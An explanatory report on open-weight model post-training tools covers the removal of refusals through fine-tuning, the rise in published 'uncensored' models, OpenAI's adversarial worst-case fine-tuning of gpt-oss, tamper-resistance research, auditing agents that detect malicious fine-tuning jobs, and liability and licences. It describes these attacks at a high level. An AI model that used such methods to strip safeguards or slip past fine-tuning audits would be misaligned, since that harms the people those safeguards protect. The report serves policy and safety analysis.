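People could remove refusals from models long before NVIDIA released NeMo RL. Removal already takes little data or computing power, so new tools can't make it much easier. Training good safety behaviour takes more work, because a developer needs examples of dangerous requests, examples of harmless requests that resemble them, and tests for both. On this argument, free tools should help people who build safeguards more than people who remove them.

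The recent surge in modified models is a partial counterexample. For 22 months, people published about 89 original modified models a month. After a free community tool appeared in November 2025, they published about 338 a month, and the number of accounts involved grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Removing safety training had evidently been inconvenient enough to deter many people, even though it needed little computing power.

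This is stronger evidence about convenient tools in general than about large vendor libraries. 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories were for models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which run on a good home computer. NVIDIA's faster training path saves little time on models that small. People also began building many more applications on modified models in mid-2025, months before the new tool appeared. 10a Labs attributes that growth to software that made the models easier to run.

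Vendors' libraries cut training costs most for large models. A large model without refusals could do more damage than a small one, but removing the refusals still takes little training. Teaching the model a dangerous skill it lacks takes more, and could require the long reinforcement learning runs that these libraries make cheaper. In that case a free library would help an attacker too, but the attacker would still need many GPUs, expert knowledge, and tasks that reward that skill.

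Free tools can also help people build safeguards, but for work like Scale AI's training of one of NVIDIA's models against profiling, free datasets and tests are likely to help more than a faster library does. Computing was probably a small part of the cost of that training.

Free tools also help safety only when the people using them want it. An insurer that fine-tunes a model to handle claims may never check whether it still refuses to explain how to make a weapon. If a free library leads 1,000 more companies to fine-tune models and 50 of them add safety data, the other 950 might each end up with a less safe model than the one they downloaded. Average safety could easily fall, even if all 50 improved their models.

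Vendors' tools probably weaken safety most through accidental loss. People who want to remove refusals can manage without NVIDIA or Microsoft, but many ordinary companies would not fine-tune a model without ready-made software. Vendors can also reduce this loss. Qi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training software should mix in safety examples by default. When they added 500 safety examples to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful answers after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%. Adding 1,000 worked no better, at 22.1%, and both figures were far above the 5.5% measured before training.

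Developers can also repair a model afterwards. Seth and colleagues' free library offers several ways to do this, the quickest of which takes only seconds. Training on code had lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 78.1% to 13.6%. The quick method brought it back to 68.0%, and a slower one raised it to 99.1%. The higher rate is not necessarily better, because harmless requests were not measured and the repaired model might be refusing many of those too.

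### OpenAI's worst-case test

A company that releases a model's weights cannot take them back, so it has to consider what others might turn the model into. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the larger one as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI trained it with web browsing on tasks related to creating biological threats, and separately on hacking contests.

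The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the level OpenAI calls "High" capability in both fields. Gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology compared with other open-weight models, but another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the work, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model.

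The study is good evidence about how much better tools can add. OpenAI used its own training software, which it calls "field-leading", and had more expertise than almost any attacker would. If its engineers could not make gpt-oss highly dangerous, a free library would probably not have let an outsider do so at the time. But the result covers one model and two kinds of harm, and OpenAI was judging its own product. A more capable open model might fail the same test, which would give its developer good reason to keep the weights private, because no later update could fix copies people had already downloaded.

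Other developers now have a precedent for this kind of worst-case test. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) treats such tests as necessary before any open-weight release. It also calls for developers to test other changes users make, such as compressing a model or merging it with another.

### Filtering and tamper resistance

A developer can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the pretraining data. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material through fine-tuning as models with safeguards added in post-training.

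*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) disputes what that result means. It argues that the apparent resistance came from the way the researchers represented the model's calculations as adjustable numbers. Two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a program could multiply its input by 2, or by 0.1 and then by 20, and get the same result. But if training changes the 20 slightly, the output moves only a tenth as far as it would if the 2 changed by the same amount. The paper reproduced the resistance in an unfiltered model, with few resources, by making a similar kind of change. If it is right, filtering may do little to stop someone from teaching a model the missing material, although the model would still lack that material when people first downloaded it.

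Filtering pretraining data would not prevent the hospital's problem, because it limits what a model knows about one subject, while ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals on every subject. Only the company that pretrains a model can filter that data, so a post-training library cannot offer filtering to downstream developers.

Other researchers have tried to train safeguards that survive later fine-tuning. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) classified fifteen of these defences and tested six. They wore away under continued training, because the defence is fixed before the person modifying the model decides how long to train. The Singapore Consensus reports that the best methods for making a model forget dangerous material, and keeping it from relearning, held for only several hundred training steps. Such methods might protect against a careless developer or a short training run, but not against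 someone willing to train for longer.

OpenAI and other large developers have adopted some of these techniques anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the techniques' effectiveness against real attacks as uncertain, partly because researchers still struggle to test safeguards reliably.

### Screening by hosted services

A company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own machines can inspect the data, test the resulting model and refuse to run it. Inspecting the data is not enough on its own. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals and still pass filters for toxic text.

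Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent access to the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. They tested it on eight kinds of attack that basic data filters had missed, and on five harmless models. The agent caught 56.2% of the attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless jobs.

Suppose a service receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which ten are malicious. At those rates, the agent would catch five or six of the malicious jobs and miss the rest. It would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, and staff would have to review everything it flagged. The real false-alarm rate is uncertain, since five harmless models cannot represent everything that customers do. But the researchers chose attacks that were hard to detect, and a service would probably catch clumsier ones more often.

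*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues against restricting open weights on the grounds that hosted models are vulnerable too. Fine-tuning damaged the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as Llama 2, so a ban on releasing weights would leave part of the problem in place. That is true, but a hosted service, unlike the publisher of an open model, can withdraw a harmful version once it finds one. It loses that advantage when customers can download the weights they have trained, as they can from Tinker.

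OpenAI is removing the risk from its own service by ending self-serve fine-tuning. But if its customers train open-weight models on their own machines instead, no outside company will screen the data or check whether the models still refuse harmful requests.

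## Whether the tools make developers depend on one vendor

A developer who trains an open-weight model on rented machines does not lose it when a company like OpenAI closes a service. But the developer still needs chips, software, a model to start from and some way of scoring answers, and may get several of these from one company. The cost of leaving that company differs for each layer:

| Layer | What leaving takes | Some alternatives |
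|---|---|---|
| Chip | New hardware, and changes to whatever the team tuned for the old chip | AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei |
| Kernels | Finding or writing versions that are as fast | AMD's and Huawei's own kernels, or new ones from AI agents |
| Library | New settings, and reconnecting the scoring programs | verl, TRL, Tunix, MindSpeed RL |
| Base model | Repeating the post-training and every test | Qwen, DeepSeek, gpt-oss, Nemotron |
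| Training data | Retraining on other data | The Allen Institute's datasets, or the team's own |
| Reward model | Retraining with another scorer | Other open reward models, human raters |
| Evaluation | Losing the comparison with earlier results, or running both tests | AILuminate, HELM Safety, private tests |
| Deployment | Setting up another inference engine | vLLM, SGLang |

NVIDIA's position is strongest in chips. Reuters' *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal* (2024) put its share of the GPU market at 84%. NVIDIA has no such lead in post-training libraries. In March 2026, Hugging Face's TRL had about 3 million downloads a month, and NVIDIA's NeMo RL had fewer GitHub stars than Google's Tunix or ByteDance's verl. Even NVIDIA's Megatron has competitors, including DeepSpeed and PyTorch's tools for splitting a model across GPUs. NVIDIA would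 gain TRL if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

A base model is harder to replace than a library. If a team stops using NeMo RL, its finished model still works, but if it changes base models, it has to redo its post-training. NVIDIA itself was still building reasoning models on Meta's Llama in May 2025, according to the timeline Interconnects published with its Catanzaro interview. By December it had Nemotron 3 Nano, which it pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. Few of Llama's other users could afford to do that, so to replace Llama, most would have to pick another company's model.

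Developers are increasingly choosing Chinese models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* found that Google, Meta and OpenAI had lost much of their share of Hugging Face downloads to community groups and Chinese companies, especially DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. In the year to August 2025, models from Chinese developers made up about 17% of downloads, compared with about 16% for those from American companies.

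Relying on one model family can mislead researchers as well. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with random rewards. Its score on a standard test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. A researcher who tested a new method only on Qwen could therefore credit the method for gains that came from a quirk of the model, and a library's maker could then make that method a default.

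### Moving a training job off NVIDIA's chips

Suppose the insurance team that trained its claims model with NeMo RL wants cheaper hardware. Its old claims, its scoring program and its tests are ordinary text and code, so they carry over unchanged. The rest depends on where the team goes:

| Part of the job | AMD | Google | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | verl, with AMD's additions | Tunix | verl or MindSpeed RL |
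| Training code | PyTorch, with new settings | Rewritten for JAX | PyTorch, with new settings |
| Model weights | Usually load directly | Converted for JAX | Load directly or need converting, depending on the training engine |
| Generating answers | vLLM or SGLang | A version of vLLM for TPUs | A version of vLLM for Ascend |
| Custom CUDA kernels | Converted and retuned | Rewritten | Rewritten |

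Moving from NVIDIA to AMD is probably easiest, because their GPUs work in much the same way and verl already supports both. Moving to Google's chips requires the most code changes. Huawei's chips are a realistic choice mainly for teams in China.

Suppose the team rents 64 NVIDIA GPUs at $3 an hour each and trains a 70-billion-parameter model for 1,000 steps. NVIDIA measured 147 seconds per step with its faster training path, so the run would take about 41 hours and cost $7,840. If a rival offers equally fast chips for $2.25 an hour, the team would save $1,960 per run. If switching takes one engineer six weeks, at $300,000 a year, it would cost about $35,000, and the team would need 18 runs to recover the money.

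The rival's chips may be slower. If they only matched the speed of NVIDIA's slower, more portable path, 230 seconds per step, the run would take 64 hours and cost $9,200. The job would then cost 17% more even though the chips are 25% cheaper.

The penalty shrinks when generating answers takes up more of each step, because both of NVIDIA's paths generate at about the same speed. In another NVIDIA test, which used 128 GPUs and had answers almost twice as long on average, generation took 287 of the step's 445 seconds. If the other parts of the step slowed down in the same proportions as before, it would take about 645 seconds and the rival's chips would cost 9% more. If those chips also generated answers 20% faster, the two would cost about the same.

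The slowdown used in these estimates comes from tests on NVIDIA's own chips with an early version of NeMo RL. Tests that run the same complete post-training job on two companies' hardware are hard to find. The 2026 comparisons of AMD and NVIDIA measured finished models, and Huawei compared its library with others only on its own Ascend chips.

The team also has to check that the new setup trains the model equally well. NVIDIA compared its two paths by plotting how the reward rose during training, and the curves matched. The insurance team could do a short training run on both kinds of chip, compare the rewards, and then test both models for accuracy and refusals. The rewards won't match exactly, because the chips round numbers differently, but a lasting gap would suggest a bug.

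### Evidence that developers can leave

The code is becoming easier to move between vendors. verl already runs on three companies' chips, and Google has tried to remove the biggest obstacle in the table, the move from PyTorch to JAX. PyTorch normally runs operations one at a time, while Google's compiler works best when it has the whole program in advance. Older software for connecting the two never became as convenient as running PyTorch on a GPU. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Google was working with Meta on TorchTPU, a project to make PyTorch run properly on TPUs, and was considering open-sourcing parts of it.

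China offers the best evidence that a separate set of software can work. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA. When DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model that September, Huawei's chips could run it the same day. DeepSeek published kernels in both CUDA and TileLang, a newer programming language that makes kernels easier to adapt to other chips. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei's hardware.

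Leaving NVIDIA may still be difficult. US export rules gave Chinese companies little choice but to switch, and the Chinese government encouraged them to buy local chips. A bank in Frankfurt that can buy NVIDIA's GPUs freely has less reason to put up with immature software. Companies that tune their code for Huawei's Ascend chips may also come to depend on Huawei.

If AI agents cut the insurance team's move from six weeks to one, and the new chips were fast enough, the team would recover the cost of the move in three runs.

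### Shared data and shared blind spots

A model keeps what it has learned when a developer moves it to different chips. If a developer trains a model with NVIDIA's reward model and then runs it on AMD's GPUs, the model still has the preferences it learned from the reward model, and the developer can remove them only with further training.

Annotators for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset scored answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They had to follow some guideline on how long a good answer should be, or how far to trust a user's account of their symptoms. A hospital that trains its model with a reward model trained on these scores adopts that guideline, perhaps without reading it.

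Reward models also pick up preferences that nobody intended. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that much of the improvement in reward during training came from longer answers. Training with a rule that rewarded only length reproduced most of the apparent gains in quality. If a hundred teams used the same reward model with this flaw, all their models would tend to be wordy.

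In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for less obvious flaws in reward models. They had ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed widely, even between models with similar purposes. Some models gave low scores to words for certain groups of people, probably because they had learned from safety training that such words often appear in offensive text.

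Because of these differences, a developer's choice of reward model matters, but developers who choose different ones need not share the same flaws. The base model may affect a reward model as much as the ratings do. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships. The difference remained when they trained both kinds on the same preference data. Two reward models from different companies may therefore differ less than they seem to if both were built on Qwen.

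Finished models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose at random among three wrong options. Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, had more errors in common, but so did the most accurate models, even when their developers were different. Shared post-training tools can't be the whole explanation, and the study did not measure how much they contribute.

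Shared mistakes matter most when one model checks another. Suppose a hospital's model fails to refuse 5% of dangerous requests, and its guard model misses 5% too. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.25% of dangerous requests, or 25 in 10,000. If both learned from similar examples, the guard might miss half of the requests that the main model fails to refuse. Both would then fail on 250 in 10,000, ten times as many, even though each model's failure rate when tested alone is still 5%.

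Developers often use one language model to grade another's answers, and these grades can also be distorted when the two models share the same judgement. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own. A developer who uses models from the same family to score answers during training and to grade the trained model may never notice this bias.

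Developers use the same datasets because good data is expensive to produce. In the Interconnects interview, Catanzaro said that NVIDIA runs costly experiments to learn how to mix its datasets and is happy for others to use the results. Lambert said that developers had long had only two or three serious choices for the best open pretraining dataset, partly because publishing one carries legal risk. NVIDIA therefore gave developers more choice by releasing its own. A small team that wrote its own preference data instead of using HelpSteer2 would have different blind spots, and quite possibly worse ones. The team can get some of the benefit of both approaches by training on shared data, then using a guard model from another family and a few hundred test questions written by its own staff.

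### How NeMo-Aligner ended

Developers also depend on a library's maker to keep it working. Shen and colleagues described NeMo-Aligner in a paper in May 2024. On 15 May 2025 NVIDIA announced that it no longer actively maintained the library and told users to move to NeMo RL. On 19 November NVIDIA archived the code, so people could still read and copy it but not report bugs or propose changes. The project's page still listed NVIDIA's plans to make PPO training more stable, although NVIDIA had put a notice at the top telling people to stop using the library.

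Probably few people had to. One index of scientific software recorded 211 downloads of the library in a month, though that count excludes anyone who got it in NVIDIA's ready-made software packages. The index also listed 122 unresolved bug reports and requests.

Moving from NeMo-Aligner to NeMo RL took work, because NeMo-Aligner saved models in the format of NVIDIA's wider NeMo software, whereas NeMo RL works directly with Hugging Face's format. NeMo-Aligner also supported SteerLM, an NVIDIA method that lets users adjust traits such as an answer's complexity. NVIDIA's current guide to NeMo's training tools lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, but not SteerLM. A team that relied on SteerLM might have had to change its method as well as its library.

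The Apache licence let anyone fork NeMo-Aligner, which means copying the code and developing it separately. About 100 people or organisations had forked it on GitHub, although many developers do this only to try out a small change. Keeping a fork working is harder because NeMo-Aligner relies on NVIDIA's NeMo software, and NVIDIA has been splitting NeMo into separate libraries and limiting the original one to speech. Anyone who maintained a fork would have to keep using old versions of NeMo or adapt NeMo-Aligner to the new libraries themselves.

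Some companies fork these libraries. Arcee AI, which builds language models, maintains a modified copy of NVIDIA's *NeMo RL* for internal use. It publishes the code but offers no support. Arcee can keep training if NVIDIA stops maintaining NeMo RL, but a hospital using Arcee's fork could not count on Arcee to fix bugs.

The right to fork therefore only limits the damage. If maintaining NeMo-Aligner took, say, half of one engineer's time ($150,000 a year) and moving to NeMo RL took two months of work ($50,000 once), almost everyone would move. If NVIDIA had offered no successor, most users could have moved to verl or TRL, perhaps at greater cost. Unlike a large bank, a graduate student with a half-finished thesis could not pay to maintain a fork.

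NeMo-Aligner is a mild case of vendor dependence. NVIDIA named a successor in the same notice and waited six months before archiving the code. Users lost time but no models, unlike the OpenAI customers whose tuned models will stop working. A company that may have to repeat its training years later, for example to satisfy a regulator, should still keep its own copy of the library and everything needed to run it.

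### What competition authorities are asking

France has looked most directly at NVIDIA's software. French investigators searched NVIDIA's local offices in September 2023 during a cloud computing inquiry, which led to a separate case against the company. In mid-2024 the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, published an opinion on generative AI. Heise online's *France wants to take action against Nvidia's AI dominance* reports that the opinion listed abuse by chip suppliers as the first risk and named CUDA. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the official in charge said the investigation was near its end but gave no date for a decision.

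The French opinion placed NVIDIA at only some layers of the AI industry and listed Hugging Face, which NVIDIA now plans to own, separately as a model developer.

The European Commission examined NVIDIA's software when the company bought Run:ai, a start-up whose software divides a pool of GPUs among many jobs. It asked customers whether NVIDIA had offered them discounts for buying software and hardware together. PYMNTS's *EU Probes Nvidia Over Alleged Bundling Practices Amid Run:ai Acquisition Scrutiny* reports that the Commission also asked how customers' businesses would change if NVIDIA made Run:ai's software open source. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urged the Commission not to be reassured by that prospect. Its *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* argues that technology companies often use the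 term "open source" in ways that strengthen their market power.

The Commission cleared the deal without conditions in December 2024. Data Center Dynamics reports that the Commission considered NVIDIA dominant in data center GPUs. But it concluded that NVIDIA had neither the ability nor the incentive to make its GPUs work badly with rival programs, because widely used tools already ensured compatibility. Run:ai's competitors had confirmed this, according to the decision published by EU Reporter. The finding is good evidence against lock-in for programs that share out GPUs. It is much weaker evidence about kernels, because a program that assigns a job to a GPU doesn't have to make the job run fast on another company's chip.

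NVIDIA went to court anyway, arguing that the Commission had no power to review such a small deal. The judgment, due on 16 December 2026, could affect the Hugging Face purchase. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, explains that the Commission normally reviews a deal only if at least two of the companies involved each have EU sales above €250 million. Hugging Face is below that threshold, with worldwide revenue of only about $150 million. NVIDIA agreed to pay about 86 times that revenue, so it presumably values the company for more than its current sales.

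Ten civil society groups have asked European authorities to investigate NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. They accept that open models could make Europe less dependent on a few model companies, but fear that the purchase would make it more dependent on NVIDIA for chips. NVIDIA's promise to keep Hugging Face open to all hardware will probably be the central issue, according to MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*.

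The US Justice Department has been investigating NVIDIA's conduct since Joe Biden's presidency. Stan reports that the inquiry covers its deals, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured chip buyers. Officials have also asked whether NVIDIA could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. Silicon UK's *EU Probes Nvidia AI Chip Business Practices* described a similar American concern, that the Run:ai deal would make it harder for customers to switch to other chips.

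Other US antitrust concerns about NVIDIA have little to do with free software. The Justice Department is examining whether NVIDIA arranged its $20 billion deal with the chip company Groq as a licence to avoid a merger review, according to Stanciuc's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (2026). LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) reports that NVIDIA also risks a lawsuit over the financing it arranged to help smaller cloud companies buy its chips. None of this has yet led to charges.

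China has gone further. In September 2025 its regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken competition law. The case stems from NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which China approved in 2020 on conditions that included fair supply to Chinese customers. Game Industry Library (2026), summarising NVIDIA's annual report, links the finding to the less powerful chips that NVIDIA sold in China to comply with US export rules. The complaint is therefore about access to NVIDIA's hardware, not about CUDA or the post-training libraries. A regulator trying to make Chinese companies less dependent on NVIDIA would be unlikely to demand more of its chips.

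If an authority decided to act on software, it could require Hugging Face to support AMD's chips as well as it supports NVIDIA's, or stop NVIDIA from offering discounts on bundles. It would find it harder to act against a free reward model that thousands of developers chose because it was good, since NVIDIA would have excluded nobody and each developer could choose another. The models trained with that reward model might still all share its mistakes.

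## Who answers for a model's behaviour after it is modified

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model inherits other people's decisions, including any preferences it picks up from a shared reward model. Suppose a hospital in Munich downloads a model, buys example conversations from a data supplier, and uses NVIDIA's NeMo RL to train the model to answer patients' questions about their medicines. The chatbot later tells a patient to double her dose of a blood thinner, and she ends up in intensive care. Four organisations influenced that answer:

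| Organisation | What it decides | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | What the model knows, its first refusals and its licence | What others do with the downloaded weights |
| Tool vendor | The library's methods, default settings and example recipes | What the hospital rewards |
| Data supplier | Which answers its examples present as good | What other data the hospital adds |
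| Hospital | The final training, the tests, the guard model and who may use the chatbot | What the model learned in pretraining |

The hospital has final control over the chatbot, since it can retrain the weights, put a guard model in front of them or choose not to use the chatbot. But it probably knows the least about why the model behaves as it does. Training on the supplier's examples may have weakened the model's refusals, and the hospital would find out only by testing. The original developer understands the model better but cannot change a copy that the hospital has already downloaded.

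### Who compensates the patient

New EU product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless.

A company counts as a product's manufacturer if it develops the product for its own use or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. Turning a general model into a source of dosage advice probably counts as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's purpose and adds a risk. The patient's claim would therefore be mainly against the hospital, or against a contractor that built the chatbot for it.

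The maker of a defective component can be liable too, but the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer's library is clearly exempt, but NVIDIA's NeMo RL is harder to judge, because NVIDIA charges nothing for it but benefits when people use it on NVIDIA chips. No court has yet decided whether that makes the release commercial. The data supplier was paid, so its contract with the hospital will probably determine how much of the cost it bears.

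In the United States, the patient would have to rely mostly on state law. She could sue the hospital for negligent care, but would find it harder to show that a distant model developer or library maker was negligent.

Under the EU rules, a company cannot use a contract to avoid liability to an injured person, but it can use one to make another company cover its losses, as NVIDIA's model licences do.

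### How NVIDIA changed its model licences

NVIDIA has loosened its conditions for open models in several steps:

| Term | April 2025 | October 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakening a guardrail | Ends the user's rights | Ends them unless the user has a similar guardrail | No condition | No condition |
| NVIDIA's "Trustworthy AI" terms | Apply | Apply | Absent | Absent |
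| Permission to use the model | Revocable | Revocable | Irrevocable, except after certain lawsuits | Irrevocable, except after certain lawsuits |
| Claims by third parties | User covers NVIDIA's losses | User covers NVIDIA's losses | User covers NVIDIA's losses | User covers NVIDIA's losses |

NVIDIA's Open Model License Agreement of 28 April (NVIDIA, 2025) automatically ended a user's right to use the model if they bypassed, disabled or reduced "the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in it. The clause did not require intent, so a hospital that accidentally weakened a model's refusals could have lost that right if a court accepted that trained-in refusals were a guardrail.

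NVIDIA (2025) relaxed this condition on 24 October. Users could now remove a guardrail and keep the licence if they had a "substantially similar" one that suited the intended use. For example, the hospital could have replaced a refusal that blocked legitimate questions about overdoses with a guard model that let doctors ask them. It would still have had to follow NVIDIA's separate Trustworthy AI terms.

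NVIDIA first dropped both conditions in its Nemotron Open Model License of 15 December (NVIDIA, 2025), which also made its permission irrevocable. Its general Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April (NVIDIA, 2026), has almost the same wording without the Nemotron name.

None of the four licences lists the models it covers, and a newer licence does not automatically replace the terms of an older model. A developer therefore has to check which licence is named on the model's page. The two older licences require products that use Cosmos, NVIDIA's multimodal models, to display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos". The October licence also lets NVIDIA label a model "special-purpose", meaning competent only at a narrow set of tasks. The December licence is for Nemotron releases, while the April 2026 licence can cover any model or related software that NVIDIA chooses.

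NVIDIA gives no reason for the change in the licences. Users may have pressed for it, since a company's lawyers would have good reason to dislike a licence that could end because of a side effect of training. NVIDIA may also have wanted its models to qualify for the EU's lighter rules on open-source AI, or wanted more people to use them.

The old condition was probably hard to enforce, since NVIDIA cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines. But it gave the company grounds to object when someone published a Nemotron model modified to remove its refusals. NVIDIA now has the guidance it wrote with Microsoft, which recommends safeguards but is not binding.

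NVIDIA has given up its say over users' safeguards but still expects users to pay for the consequences. If the Munich patient won €500,000 from NVIDIA over a model under any of these licences, NVIDIA could ask the hospital to reimburse it, as far as the law allows.

Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 includes an acceptable use policy that bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and intentional attempts to remove safety measures. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks these rules. Because the ban on removing safety measures covers only intentional attempts, a hospital that weakened refusals by accident would be less likely to lose its licence than under NVIDIA's April 2025 text.

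The libraries have no such conditions. NeMo RL, verl, TRL and Tunix all use the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people train a model to do anything and disclaims responsibility for the result. Users have to cover claims against a library's makers only if they offer customers a warranty or similar promise of their own. NVIDIA's newer model licences copy much of Apache's wording but add a sentence that makes every user cover third-party claims.

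### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The EU's AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose model to document how it trained the model, among other duties. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider too. As a rule of thumb, it does so if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The company then has to document only its own changes.

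The hospital would be nowhere near this threshold. Suppose it chose Nemotron 3 Nano, which uses about 3.2 billion parameters for each token and which NVIDIA pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token:

- NVIDIA's pretraining: 6 × 3.2 billion × 25 trillion = 4.8 × 10²³ calculations
- one third of that: 1.6 × 10²³
- the hospital's training, with 50,000 conversations of 400 tokens each, used three times: 6 × 3.2 billion × 60 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁸

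The hospital would have to repeat its training almost 140,000 times to become a provider. If it could not find or estimate NVIDIA's training compute, the Commission would set the threshold at a third of 10²³ floating-point operations, still about 29,000 times the hospital's total.

Even very heavy post-training would usually not make an outside company a provider. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 5% as many GPU hours as pretraining, which would probably have been too little.

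This spares thousands of small companies a lot of paperwork. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Someone can remove most of a model's refusals with very little training, staying far below the threshold. A company that continues pretraining on nine trillion tokens of harmless text would cross it. The rule applies to companies that have almost built a new model, and it misses many dangerous modifications because they use much less computing power.

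A bank can also become a provider by adapting a general model to decide who gets a loan. However little training the bank did, the Act treats the result as a high-risk AI system and the bank as the provider of that system, though not of the underlying model. The bank must then manage the system's risks, keep records and make sure that people can oversee the system's decisions.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on the same day, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The bank therefore has fewer duties for now, while the Commission can already fine NVIDIA as a model provider.

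### How two firms share the work

Product liability and NVIDIA's licences put much of the responsibility for a modified model on the company that modified it. Whether this makes models safer depends partly on how the original developer responds. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) presents a simple mathematical model of how the two companies interact, though it covers a product's performance and not its safety.

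A general developer and a specialist, such as a medical software company, first agree on how to share revenue. The developer then builds a model with performance α₀, and the specialist raises this to α₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals α₁ and the developer receives a share δ. Their profits are:

- general developer: δα₁ − c₀α₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)α₁ − c₁(α₁ − α₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive improvement is for the developer and the specialist. Each firm's cost rises with the square of its improvement, so each step costs more than the last. The specialist keeps improving the model until another step would cost more than its share of the extra revenue, so it stops at an improvement of (1 − δ)/2c₁. The developer follows the same rule and stops at δ/2c₀.

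In the paper's illustration, the developer receives 80% of the revenue and builds a model with performance 21. The specialist raises it to 25, so they receive 20 and 5. These choices fit the equations if c₀ is about 0.019 and c₁ is 0.025. With the same costs, an even split would give different results:

| | Developer gets 80% | Developer gets 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Performance before fine-tuning | 21.0 | 13.1 |
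| Final performance | 25.0 | 23.1 |
| Developer's profit | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Specialist's profit | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| Combined profit | 16.2 | 17.3 |

When the developer and the specialist split their earnings evenly, the developer does much less of the work and the specialist does more. Together they earn more, but customers get a slightly worse product. Each firm invests according to its share, so the best arrangement for the two firms may not be the best one for their customers.

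A specialist may also find that improving the model further isn't worth the cost and sell it unchanged, which Laufer and colleagues call free-riding. If selling it unchanged would also lose money, the specialist abandons the project.

### When a safety rule makes a model less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, applied the same approach to safety. Revenue now depends on how safe the finished product is, and a regulator can set a minimum for either firm. In the simplest case, c₀ and c₁ are both 1 and revenue equals the final level of safety. If the firms always split revenue evenly, different rules have these effects:

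| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 lowers the product's safety from the 0.50 the firms would have reached without it. Without the rule, the specialist always adds 0.25 to whatever it receives, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe and reduces revenue. With the rule, the developer can contribute nothing and know that the specialist will still bring the product up to 0.49. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its whole investment. The specialist accepts this because it still makes a tiny profit.

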